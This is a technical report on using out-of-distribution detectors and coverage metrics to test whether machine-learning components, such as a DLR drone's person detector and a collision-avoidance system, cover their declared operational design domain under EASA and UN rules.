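# Using out-of-distribution detection to test whether a learned model covers its operational design domain

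## What the test asks: declared domain, training data and detector

An operational design domain, or declared domain for short, is the set of conditions in which the developers of an automated system intend it to work. For a self-driving car, that might mean motorways in one country, in daylight, without snow, up to a certain speed. The term comes from automated driving, where the engineering society SAE International defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers have specifically designed a driving automation system. BSI, the British standards body, reproduces that definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) and notes that the conditions may include the environment, the geography, the time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

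In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation requiring automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe each system's declared domain. According to the law firm Sidley, the description must cover geographic limits, types of road, weather and lighting, and other road users. A draft text on approving such vehicles, Regulation No. 185, went out to the member countries on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

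Aviation adopted the operational design domain when its regulators began to work out how to certify machine learning. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) explains that aircraft makers already wrote down operating conditions, but not formally enough for a component that depends on data. The paper quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition, which covers the parameters "together with the range and distribution" within which the learned component should operate. The definition also allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so a drone's domain could permit full speed only above a certain height. The distribution describes how often each condition is likely to occur, so a data set can stay within every limit and still have the wrong proportions.

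The team behind that paper works at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and its own drone makes a convenient example. The drone stood in for an air taxi. It carried a downward-facing camera and a neural network that detects people on the landing site. The team declared these conditions for the network:

- altitude from 20 to 50 m
- speed up to 10 m/s
- camera angle within 10 degrees either way
- position inside a marked area of the airfield at Cochstedt.

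The aircraft as a whole had wider limits (up to 100 m, 15 m/s and 45 degrees, in daylight and good weather). The network's limits are narrower because of how each condition affects the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the image, tilt changes the outline of a human body, and trees, streets, cars and houses appear beyond the airfield. Torens and colleagues set the values from the training data they had and from engineering judgment. That is a sensible start, but it doesn't show whether the network works everywhere within those limits. The test described here is a way to find out.

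### Three sets that need not match

The drone's network learned to recognise people from examples, not from a written rule. Its developers supplied aerial photographs in which each person already had a box drawn around them, and a training program adjusted the network's internal numbers until its own boxes agreed with those. What the network does with a new photograph follows from these examples. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot write a full specification of the task. So there is no full specification against which to check the model condition by condition, only the examples and the declared domain, which different people may have assembled for different reasons.

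An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the model's training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. The difference can be in how an object looks or in what kind of object it is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives the examples of a blurred road sign and a road sign of a kind absent from the training data, and suggests that a vehicle may need to handle the two differently.

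An in-distribution input can still lie outside the declared domain. Dario and colleagues found this in a public data set for training runway detectors, which holds 12,212 synthetic images of landing approaches. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64 percent, fell inside the domain they had declared for their own landing system, and they removed the rest before training. Conversely, a photograph taken at 45 m in a low winter sun would meet every limit on altitude, speed and angle in the drone's domain but might resemble nothing in its training set.

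The model scope, as Dario and colleagues call it, is the set of inputs on which the model is correct. It often extends past the training data. For example, Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work on a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and should do just as well under black ones, because ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. The model scope also has gaps where training data are plentiful. Some come from adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input too slightly for a human to notice but enough to make the model wrong. Nobody can determine the full model scope, because that would require the true answer and the model's answer for every possible input. Testers can only sample it, using data for which they know the right answers.

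### The regions C, M and B

Hodge and colleagues show most of this in one diagram. The largest area, W, is everything the system could meet in the world. W contains C, the declared domain, which in turn contains M, the part of the domain that the trained model has captured. The model still makes errors in some patches of M, labelled B. For a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere, C would equal W.

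Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. The developers made no claim about such signs, so a failure on one is not evidence against the model's coverage of its domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside C but outside M, because the model may not have learned it from so few examples. B contains a sign that the model failed to learn because the developers chose the training settings with the highest overall score, and those settings worked poorly for this sign.

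The rare sign and the badly learned sign are both gaps, meaning parts of the declared domain where the model does not meet its requirement or where nobody has shown that it does. A driver cannot tell the two apart, but the difference matters to the developer, because more photographs may well fix the first gap and do little for the second.

Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" loosely when they describe the drawing. They call M in-distribution but count the patches B, which are inside M, as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. In one passage they also attribute B partly to insufficient training data, which is how they explain the area outside M. Here, "in-distribution" has the stricter meaning of resembling the training data, so an input in B can be entirely in-distribution, and a detector can miss it. Dario and colleagues separate the two cases. They reserve "out-of-distribution"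 for inputs inside the domain that differ from the training data, and call errors on familiar inputs "in-distribution errors". They add that it is rarely possible to find the cause of such errors.

Placing M wholly inside C is another simplification, because it assumes that developers never train on anything outside the domain. Dario and colleagues draw their diagram the same way and say they chose to do so because developers generally collect data to fit a domain they have already specified. The runway images show that this assumption needs checking.

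### What a detector does, and when

An out-of-distribution detector (hereafter "detector") scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. The developers choose a threshold, and the detector flags any input whose score lies beyond it. A simple detector for the drone could use brightness alone. It would compute the average brightness of every training image, find the range that contains nearly all of these averages, and flag any new image outside that range. Torens and colleagues did this with brightness, saturation, the amount of edges in the image and a measure of its disorder. Other detectors use signals from inside the model.

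Much of a detector's appeal is that it can score an input without a label. Labelling images by hand is slow, while a detector can score a hundred thousand unlabelled images overnight. But a flag shows only that an input is unusual. Hodge and colleagues warn that people in the field often treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "unsafe", although a system can handle an unknown situation well.

Developers can use a detector during operation, to reject inputs the model may not handle, or before release, to test coverage. This report is concerned with the second use. The DLR drone is an example of the first: its software accepted the network's output only while the flight stayed within the declared domain and the image was in-distribution. Henriksson and colleagues (2023) describe both uses in an earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*.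 They suggest that the frequency of unfamiliar inputs could help developers decide whether software is ready for release and how to select and expand the domain. They also suggest that, on the road, a run of unfamiliar inputs should be treated as a possible reason to bring the car to a state of minimal risk.

The same detector can monitor images in flight and test coverage before release, but the two uses have different requirements. In flight, it has to judge each image in a fraction of a second, and every needless flag disrupts service, for example by causing an aborted landing. Before release, there is more time, and the engineers know the conditions under which they took each picture, so they can compare groups of images. To take an invented example, if the detector flags 2 percent of the images taken over dry concrete and 70 percent of those taken over wet grass, the training data probably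 contains too little wet grass, even if some individual flags are wrong. A needless flag at this stage wastes about an hour of an engineer's time. Wrongly passing a group is more serious, because the aircraft may then enter service with that gap in its training data.

### The proposal and the steps of the test

Hodge and colleagues propose this second use during model learning, when developers train and compare many candidate models, and during verification, when independent testers examine the result. They suggest that a detector can help show at both stages whether the model covers the distribution of data in the declared domain, whether the bounds of that domain need revising, and whether the model is accurate throughout it.

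To improve coverage, developers look at what kinds of input the detector flags, identify what the training set is missing and add data. They may have to repeat this several times.

A revision can widen or narrow the domain's bounds. Hodge and colleagues describe using the detector to judge whether the boundary is correct and whether it needs expanding, but they also report that engineers who find a weakly covered area currently rewrite the model's requirements or shrink the domain. Similarly, under guidance from the University of York, developers may need to define further restrictions if they cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the conditions they have defined.

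Accuracy is the proposal's most demanding requirement for a detector, and a detector in the strict sense cannot meet it, because a score for unlikeness to the training data cannot reveal errors on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues can include accuracy because they use "out-of-distribution detection" broadly, to cover methods that estimate the model's own uncertainty. Anyone with a narrower detector has to measure errors separately, on labelled data, and read the two results together. EASA also looks for more than one kind of evidence. The oversight themes in its 2026 paper on its approach to AI include testing, performance monitoring, and controls on the quality and representativeness of the data.

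The proposal takes up only a few sentences in a long review. Hodge and colleagues did not try it out, and they do not say how many flags in one part of the domain are too many. It can be written as a procedure with eight steps.

1. Write the declared domain down as parameters with ranges and expected distributions, and divide it into cells, each of them one combination of ranges such as "grass, rain, 20 to 30 m altitude".
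2. Collect inputs for every cell, separately from the training data, and label enough of them to measure errors.
3. Choose a detector, fit it to the data on which the developers trained the model, and set its threshold.
4. Check the detector on inputs that the testers already know to be familiar or unfamiliar to the model.
5. Run the detector and the model on the collected inputs, and record for each cell the flag rate (the share of inputs flagged) and the error rate (the share on which the model's output is wrong by the stated requirement).
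6. Compare the two rates cell by cell to locate the gaps.
7. Decide for each gap whether to change the data, the model or the declared domain.
8. Run the test again after any such change, since retraining can close one gap and open another.

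## Describing the domain and collecting data to test it

Testers cannot measure how much of "good weather" a data set covers, so they first have to replace such phrases with parameters. These are quantities or categories they can record for every input, such as altitude in metres or whether the ground is wet. For each parameter, they then write down the range, the distribution and any limits that depend on other parameters.

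DLR's landing-site drone can serve as an example, though the division of its domain here is invented. Testers might split altitude into three bands of 10 m, and speed and camera angle into two bands each. The camera image also depends on conditions that DLR did not list for the network, so the testers might add three ground surfaces, wet or dry ground, and three levels of daylight. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 cells. If the domain permits the higher speed only above 30 m, 36 of those cells describe forbidden flights, and the testers can drop them. They keep the cells for wet ground in bright sun, which is uncommon but not forbidden, and give them a small expected share.

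Parameters describe moving traffic less well. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes describing a road vehicle's domain as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's own motion, the motion of other road users and the surroundings. Logical rules remove scenarios that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway, and developers link every data point to the scenario it shows. The work is a doctoral proposal and has not yet been evaluated on real data sets.

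### From flight conditions to image properties

A camera-based model receives pixels, not altitudes, so somebody has to work out what each operating condition does to the image. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, did this for a network that finds the runway in pictures from the nose of a landing aircraft. They began with the flight itself and defined an approach cone by six parameters:

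- distance along the track to the aiming point, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles
- vertical path angle, from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees below the horizontal
- lateral path angle, up to 4 degrees either side
- yaw, up to 10 degrees either way
- pitch, from −8 to 0 degrees
- roll, up to 10 degrees either way.

Developers can use these numbers to compute the runway's position, size and shape in the image for every permitted approach. One matrix converts the positions of the runway's corners into coordinates centred on the camera, and another projects them onto the image. Developers can then treat the runway's position, size and shape in the image as parameters of the input.

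Weather has no such formula. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it through contrast and brightness, with written reasons for the translation and a distribution that may differ between airports, such as Toulouse and Montreal. They also sorted visible features by how much a detection should depend on them. The runway's outline and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the model must work without them. The colour of the surrounding land should not affect detection.

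The translation proved useful when the team checked its own data set, which combines synthetic pictures with frames from real landing videos. The training positions filled the whole approach cone, but the runway was rarely large in the pictures, which the team warns may bias learning for when the aircraft is close to the runway. A check on flight parameters alone would have missed this problem.

The team also restricted the domain to fit its data. It included only clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which it used to produce synthetic pictures, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. It lifted this restriction after adding Microsoft Flight Simulator as a source. Testers decide in step 7 whether data should set the domain, but they need to know early if it has, because a domain cut to fit the data will look well covered.

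Cappi and colleagues did not settle whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough, leaving that for later work. Differences between the two are likely to cause problems for a detector fitted to synthetic images, which may flag real photographs simply because they are real.

### What the rules ask for, and where they stand

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) contains objectives that an applicant for approval should meet and "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting those objectives that the agency expects to accept. Six of these items concern domain coverage.

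| Item | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| Objective DA-03 | Define the parameters of the model's declared domain and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system |
| Objective DA-04 | Write quality requirements for all the data, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of the data sets |
| Means of compliance DM-07-1 | Review completeness, for example by dividing the input space into cells and counting the points in each |
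| Means of compliance DM-07-2 | Verify that the data follow the right distribution and that the samples are independent |
| Objective DM-08 | Confirm that the domain and the data sets are appropriate; the means of compliance include test data that cover the whole domain |
| Means of compliance LM-16 | Evaluate the trained model over all pairs of domain parameters |

EASA gives no figure for how many points a cell needs or how closely a distribution must match. It expects assessors to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and considerable expert work.

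Covering every pair of values is also a weak requirement. The drone's 216 cells contain only 93 pairs (wet ground with low light, for example), and every image covers 15 of them, so a dozen well-chosen combinations are enough to include all 93. A tester who collects images for only those combinations would leave about 200 cells empty and could miss an error that appears only when three conditions coincide.

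The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as its response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to carry this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026 EASA gave aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific a list of its recent work, which did not include a second proposal. The list did include Issue 03 of the concept paper, which was still a proposal and had been open for comments until 12 August.

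The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, are drafting it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) described it as the first international standard on industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. In a 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the drafting committee was aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still showed a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The delay matters for DA-03 because EASA expects the definition of a domain's parameters to come from industry standards.

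In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which is valid for three years. ISO can extend it once and must then replace or withdraw it.

### Which cells the data must reach

Counting points per cell shows little about coverage until someone decides which cells are required. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026) offers a procedure for this. The team, at DLR, tried it on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. VerticalCAS takes five inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. The team divided these inputs into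 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 cells, or about 55.3 million.

Developers first group parameters that describe similar conditions. For example, they could combine the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter if they check that doing so hides no dangerous differences. The team skipped this step for VerticalCAS because it has so few inputs.

Next, the developers look for dependencies between the domain's parameters. Some follow exactly from physics. Others appear only as statistical patterns in data, which make a combination of values unlikely but not impossible. If every possible cell must contain data, the developers still have to cover the unlikely cells unless the certification authority agrees to leave them out.

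They then turn the dependencies into constraints and remove cells. In VerticalCAS an aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and the team counts a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a near collision. If the other aircraft flies level, a near collision is possible within *t* seconds only if the present difference in altitude is at most

100 + (3,200 / 60) × *t* feet.

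With 10 seconds left, that limit is about 633 feet, and two aircraft in any cell beyond it cannot come dangerously close in the time remaining. With more than about 26 seconds left, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet, the edge of the domain, so it excludes no cells. The team also removed the cells in which the aircraft are already moving apart.

The developers choose the size of the cells only at this stage, using finer divisions where a small change in a parameter matters more for safety. For its demonstration, the team treated all values as equally critical and made each altitude step 30 feet, a little less than the height of an Airbus A320.

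Last comes the count. A cell is covered if at least one data point falls inside it, and the coverage ratio is

covered cells / required cells.

Only a ratio of 1 is sufficient. If the ratio is lower, the developers get a list of the empty cells, create a new scenario for each, run the new scenarios and count again.

For VerticalCAS, the team had 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier work. It first collapsed two inputs, the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed, into a single value each, which cut the number of cells from 55.3 million to 192,000. The data reached 6,455 of these, or 3.36 percent. The constraints then removed about 60 percent of the cells and left 76,416, of which the data reached 2,001, or 2.62 percent. More than two-thirds of the cells the data had reached were ones the procedure treats as irrelevant. These results show that a large data set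 can cover little of the domain, but they do not discredit the simulations, which the team had not designed for coverage.

Some parts of the 60 percent cut are better justified than others. The altitude limit is based on physics, but removing the cells in which the aircraft are moving apart is more questionable. A wrong "descend" advisory to an aircraft that is climbing safely away could create a danger, and testers would look for that mistake in the removed cells. Collapsing the two inputs was also a far larger reduction than applying the constraints. Even a ratio of 1 would cover only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level.

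A covered cell does not prove correct behaviour either. One point inside a cell shows only that somebody ran the model there. The model may have been wrong at that point, or right there and wrong a few feet away. Stefani and colleagues support this with an argument from software testing, where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if it disturbs the program's state and the disturbance reaches the output. Their method handles only parameters that are continuous or that developers can place on a scale, so a parameter like the drone's ground surface would need separate treatment.

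### Whether the proportions are right

Data can include examples from every cell and still be mostly of one kind. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues address this by comparing each parameter's distribution in the data with a target distribution.

They rank the possible sources for the target: real operating data first, then reference simulations, then a physical argument, then expert knowledge or an existing standard. If a developer has none of these, the parameter counts as undefined and needs more investigation. A physical argument can supply the target for the time until two aircraft are closest, for example. If a simulator records each encounter at a steady rate from 55 seconds down to zero, every value should occur about equally often.

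To measure the mismatch they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let P(x) be the target share of category x and Q(x) its share in the data. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all categories. The result is zero if the shares agree exactly and grows as they drift apart. Suppose that half of the drone's landings will be on concrete, 30 percent on dry grass and 20 percent on wet grass, but that the test photographs have other proportions.

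| Surface | Target P | Data Q | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.168 |
| Dry grass | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| Wet grass | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.277 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.164 |

Nearly all of the mismatch comes from wet grass. The order of P and Q also matters. Swapping them gives a sum of 0.121, because the formula then weights wet grass by its small share of the data instead of the larger share it will have in operation. A coverage test should therefore put the target distribution first.

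The formula divides by zero if a category has no data, so Stefani and colleagues assign such a category a share of one in a million. If the photographs showed no wet grass and 30 percent dry grass, the divergence would be about 2.27 with this floor and about 0.89 with a floor of one in a thousand. A tester should therefore report the floor along with the result.

They propose bands for reading the number, alongside bands for another measure, Cramér's V.

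| Rating | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 and above | 0.40 and above |

These thresholds are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits, and the two measures can give different ratings. The drone's photographs rate "moderate" on divergence but "fail" on Cramér's V, at 0.45. Stefani and colleagues first require every bin in a parameter's range to contain data, and then require the parameter to pass on both measures, for example with "good" or better.

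The original plan for the collision-avoidance data was to use the chi-squared test, which EASA names in DM-07-2 and which an earlier study by EASA and Collins Aerospace had used. The test compares the number of samples in each category with the number that the target predicts, to judge whether chance could explain the difference. If the proportions stay the same, its statistic grows with the number of samples. For example, suppose the target is an even split between two categories and the data divide 50.2 to 49.8. With 1,000 samples the statistic is 0.016, far below the usual limit of 3.84, and the data pass. With 1.97 million samples it is 31.5, and the test rejects the data, although the difference is too small to matter in practice. In the collision-avoidance data, the test rejected even the time to closest approach, which followed its uniform target almost perfectly.

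Cramér's V removes this effect by dividing the statistic by the number of samples and taking the square root. In the even-split example, V is 0.004 at either sample size. For the time to closest approach in the vertical system, V was 0.0013.

Other inputs scored poorly. Relative altitude had data in 89.65 percent of its bins, yet its divergence was 1.04 because the simulated encounters clustered near zero while the target spread across the whole range. The target was partly at fault, since the team had assumed a broad normal distribution from expert knowledge and acknowledges that real encounters also concentrate at small altitude differences. A poor score can therefore mean that either the data or the target is wrong, and determining which requires operating records.

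Comparing one parameter at a time can also miss gaps in how conditions combine. A data set could have the right shares of wet ground and low sun but no examples of both together. The August paper therefore pairs this check with the completeness check from April.

### How many images a cell needs

One image covers a cell, but it takes many more to say anything about the error rate there. Suppose that the model's true error rate in a cell is 5 percent. It then has a 0.95 chance of being right on one random image, and a chance of 0.95ⁿ of being right on *n* independent images. For 58 images that comes to 5.1 percent, and for 59 images to 4.8 percent. So if the model makes no error on 59 images, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate in the cell is at most 5 percent. For any other limit *p*, the number of images without an error is

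*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

A limit of 1 percent takes 299 images, and a limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

These minimum numbers assume that the model makes no errors. If it makes one, testers need 93 images instead of 59 to support the same 5 percent limit on the error rate. They should fix the number of images and the permitted errors in advance, because collecting more images until the result looks good invalidates the 95 percent confidence level. A model with a true error rate of only 1 percent still has about a 45 percent chance of failing a 59-image test that permits no errors.

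The drone's 216 cells need 12,744 labelled images at 59 per cell, or 64,584 at 299 per cell. An error rate of 5 percent would be far too high for most safety-critical functions, so 59 images per cell can help find bad cells but cannot show that a cell is safe. Among 100 cells with a true error rate just above 5 percent, about five will by chance show no error in 59 images.

The calculation assumes that each image is an independent random draw from the conditions in the cell, but consecutive video frames are not independent. If a tester takes ten images from each of six flights, and the ten from each flight are so alike that the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong, the sample size is effectively six. With six successes, the tester can claim only that the error rate is at most 39 percent. Cappi and colleagues describe the same dilemma in their runway data, where thousands of pictures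 of one runway are too alike but a few dozen per runway may miss the unusual cases. Adding runways, or flights on different days, helps more than adding frames.

The test images must also be separate from the training images. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the two sets to share no data points. Ideally, it would have testers use real data, supplemented by synthetic data. It warns that if the results lead developers to change the data or the training settings, the old test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new, independent one.

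Rare conditions make it hard for a data set to be both complete and representative. If wet grass in low sun makes up 0.5 percent of landings, a data set with the right proportions needs 11,800 images to include 59 of that kind. Testers usually collect extra images of rare conditions and then weight each condition's error rate by its expected share of landings. If a condition accounts for 1 percent of landings and the model is wrong on 10 percent of those images and on 1 percent of the rest, the overall error rate is 1.09 percent. Testers need the error rate for each condition as well as the overall rate, because the overall rate hides the model's poor performance in the rare condition.

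### Conditions nobody listed

All of these counts depend on the list of parameters. If the drone's testers fly at an airfield where the grass is mown, they may fill every grass cell with photographs of mown grass. The coverage ratio would still be 1, the proportions would match, and each cell would have its 59 images. But because grass height is not on the list, these figures would not show that the network has never been given an image of a person standing waist-deep in a meadow.

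Describing the domain with more parameters helps, but no list of them can be complete. EASA warns that a few measured properties may be "too shallow" for images, and that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds". Checking coverage of the listed parameters also reveals little about how the model represents its inputs. Stefani and colleagues point out that a network may treat two very different inputs as nearly the same, or two similar inputs as quite different.

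One remedy EASA describes, from earlier work with the company Daedalean, is a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it is in-distribution. The probability should be high for familiar data and low for unfamiliar data, and checking it requires no labels. A detector applies the same idea to single images. Because it computes its score from the image and not from the tester's list of parameters, tall grass can raise the score even if the list omits it. Testers who find a cluster of such images can decide whether to add the missing parameter.

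The detector can reveal a condition missing from the team's list only if that condition appears in the test data. Images staged to cover the list will mostly show what the team already had in mind, so the test collection also needs images from ordinary flights over varied sites that were not planned to match the list. The team can collect many of these because the detector needs no labels.

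## Choosing a detector and a threshold

Whether tall grass raises a detector's score depends on what the detector measures. Some detectors measure the image itself, others use the model's intermediate activations, and others use only its output. Each kind can reveal different gaps in coverage, and testers can usually run more than one.

### Properties of the image

The cheapest detectors compute a few numbers from the pixels. Dario and colleagues borrowed the four that DLR had used for its drone: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the pixels spread over the possible grey levels. If pᵢ is the share of pixels at level i, then

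H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ.

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, an image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and an image that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. Fog lowers the entropy because it narrows the range of greys in the image.

To set the range for each property, the team fitted a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to the training values and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1 percent. They flagged an image if any value fell outside its range, so each added check can flag more familiar images. If four checks each flag 1 percent of familiar images and are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent.

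This kind of detector needs no access to the model. It can reveal that the training data lack some kind of lighting, weather, blur or sensor noise, but it is nearly useless for finding missing content, since a photograph of a person in a wheelchair can have ordinary brightness. It also checks one property at a time, so a dark, colourful image will pass if the training data include some dark images and some colourful ones, even if none was both.

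### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that developers train to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. The middle layer holds far fewer numbers than the image, so the network can make good copies only by exploiting regularities in its training images. Images without those regularities tend to come out badly. The score is the average squared difference between each of the n pixels xᵢ and its copy x̂ᵢ:

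error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

Suppose four pixels have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the autoencoder returns 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean squared error is (0 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.005. If the autoencoder returns 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 for an unfamiliar pattern of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.09, eighteen times as large.

Unlike the four image properties, reconstruction error can respond to shapes and objects, but it requires designing a second network and training it on the same images as the model. If this network's middle layer is too wide, the network will copy even unfamiliar images well. The error also depends on how much detail an image contains, so an unfamiliar stretch of plain concrete may score lower than a familiar hedge. Some versions avoid this by checking for unusual values in the middle layer instead of using the reconstruction error.

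### Distances between features

A neural network converts an image into successive lists of numbers called features. Images that the network processes similarly have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Let z be the features of the new image, μ the average features of the training images and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The distance is

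D = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

If the features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is calculated by dividing each feature's squared difference from its average by that feature's variance, adding the results and taking the square root. Suppose two features have an average of 0 and variances of 1 and 9. The point (3, 0) has a distance of √(9/1) = 3, and the point (0, 3) has a distance of √(9/9) = 1. Both points have a Euclidean distance of 3 from the average, but a value of 3 is unusual for the first feature and common for the second. For a model with several classes, the usual detector computes one average per class and uses the distance to the nearest.

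With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand images. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) therefore blends the estimated matrix with a much simpler one that treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable, in proportions set by a formula.

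Measuring distance from a single average can also mislead. Suppose half of a drone's training images show concrete and have features near (−5, 0), and half show grass and have features near (5, 0). The average is (0, 0), so a new image with those features would get a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no training image lies near it. Averages per class would not help, because the drone's network has only one class, "person".

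A nearest-neighbour detector avoids the problem by storing the features of every training image and scoring a new input by its distance to the k-th closest stored point. Suppose the stored points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 5), and k is 2. The point (1, 1) scores 1. The point (5, 4) scores 5.66, because only one stored point is close to it. With k = 1, (5, 4) would also score 1, so a single odd training image would make nearby inputs look familiar. Storage is rarely a difficulty, since 6,000 images with 2,048 features each come to about 12 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop.

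Testers also have to choose which layer supplies the features. Lee and colleagues compared layers using AUROC, the most common measure of a detector. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. In a network that finds objects in everyday photographs, AUROC was 93.0 percent at the end of the backbone, the general-purpose part of the network. It fell to between 60 and 82 percent in the next layers, which serve only to recognise the known classes. Lee and colleagues explain that training allows these later layers to discard features that do not help with the known classes, which may include the features that distinguish unfamiliar objects.

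### The model's outputs

A classifier ends with one number per class, its logits. The softmax function turns the logits v into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = e^(vⱼ) / Σ e^(vᵢ).

The simplest output-based detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. The energy score uses the sum in the denominator instead:

E = −ln Σ e^(vᵢ).

A higher energy means a less familiar input.

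| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | −5.0 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.44 | −1.8 |
| 0, −4, −5 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

Both scores separate the first input from the second. The third input's logits have the same differences as the first's, and softmax depends only on those differences, so its softmax score is also 0.98. Its energy is much higher because all its logits are low.

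These scores take very little computation, but they work only if the model's confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs, and it often does not. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, trained four networks on the same small photographs with the same settings. They tested three output-based detectors on 10,000 images of random noise, which should be easy to tell from photographs. With one network, AUROC was between 95 and 99 percent for all three detectors. With another, it was 5.5, 6.0 and 33.0 percent, worse than guessing, because that network was usually more confident about noise than about photographs.

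### Disagreement among several models

Developers can train the same kind of network several times from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. Suppose five networks give the probability that a shape is a person as 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For a more unusual shape, they might give 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

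If all five networks output 0.5, the standard deviation is zero. They all treat the image as ambiguous, perhaps because the training data included many blurred shapes, only some of which were people. More images of the same kind would probably not help. The standard deviation can distinguish this case from an unfamiliar image, whereas the maximum probability can be low in both.

Five networks take five times as much computing to train and run. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less computing, runs one network several times and switches off a random selection of its units each time. With either method, networks trained on the same pictures can all give the same wrong answer. The score also describes a group of models trained in the same way, but only one of them will go into the aircraft.

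### Gaps in the data and gaps in the model

A detector fitted to raw images shows whether the training data cover a condition, while one fitted to the model's features shows whether an input's features resemble those from training. The two can give different results. Fog may change brightness and entropy so much that the first detector flags every foggy picture, while the features barely change because the network learned to rely on outlines that remain visible in fog. A crouching person under an umbrella may fall within the training range on all four image properties and still produce features unlike any in training.

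Dario and colleagues would not count the second kind, which uses the model's features and outputs, as out-of-distribution detection. They argue that features and outputs reflect both the input and the model's interpretation of it, so an alarm could come from unfamiliar data or from a misreading of familiar data. That is a good reason to run both kinds and compare them.

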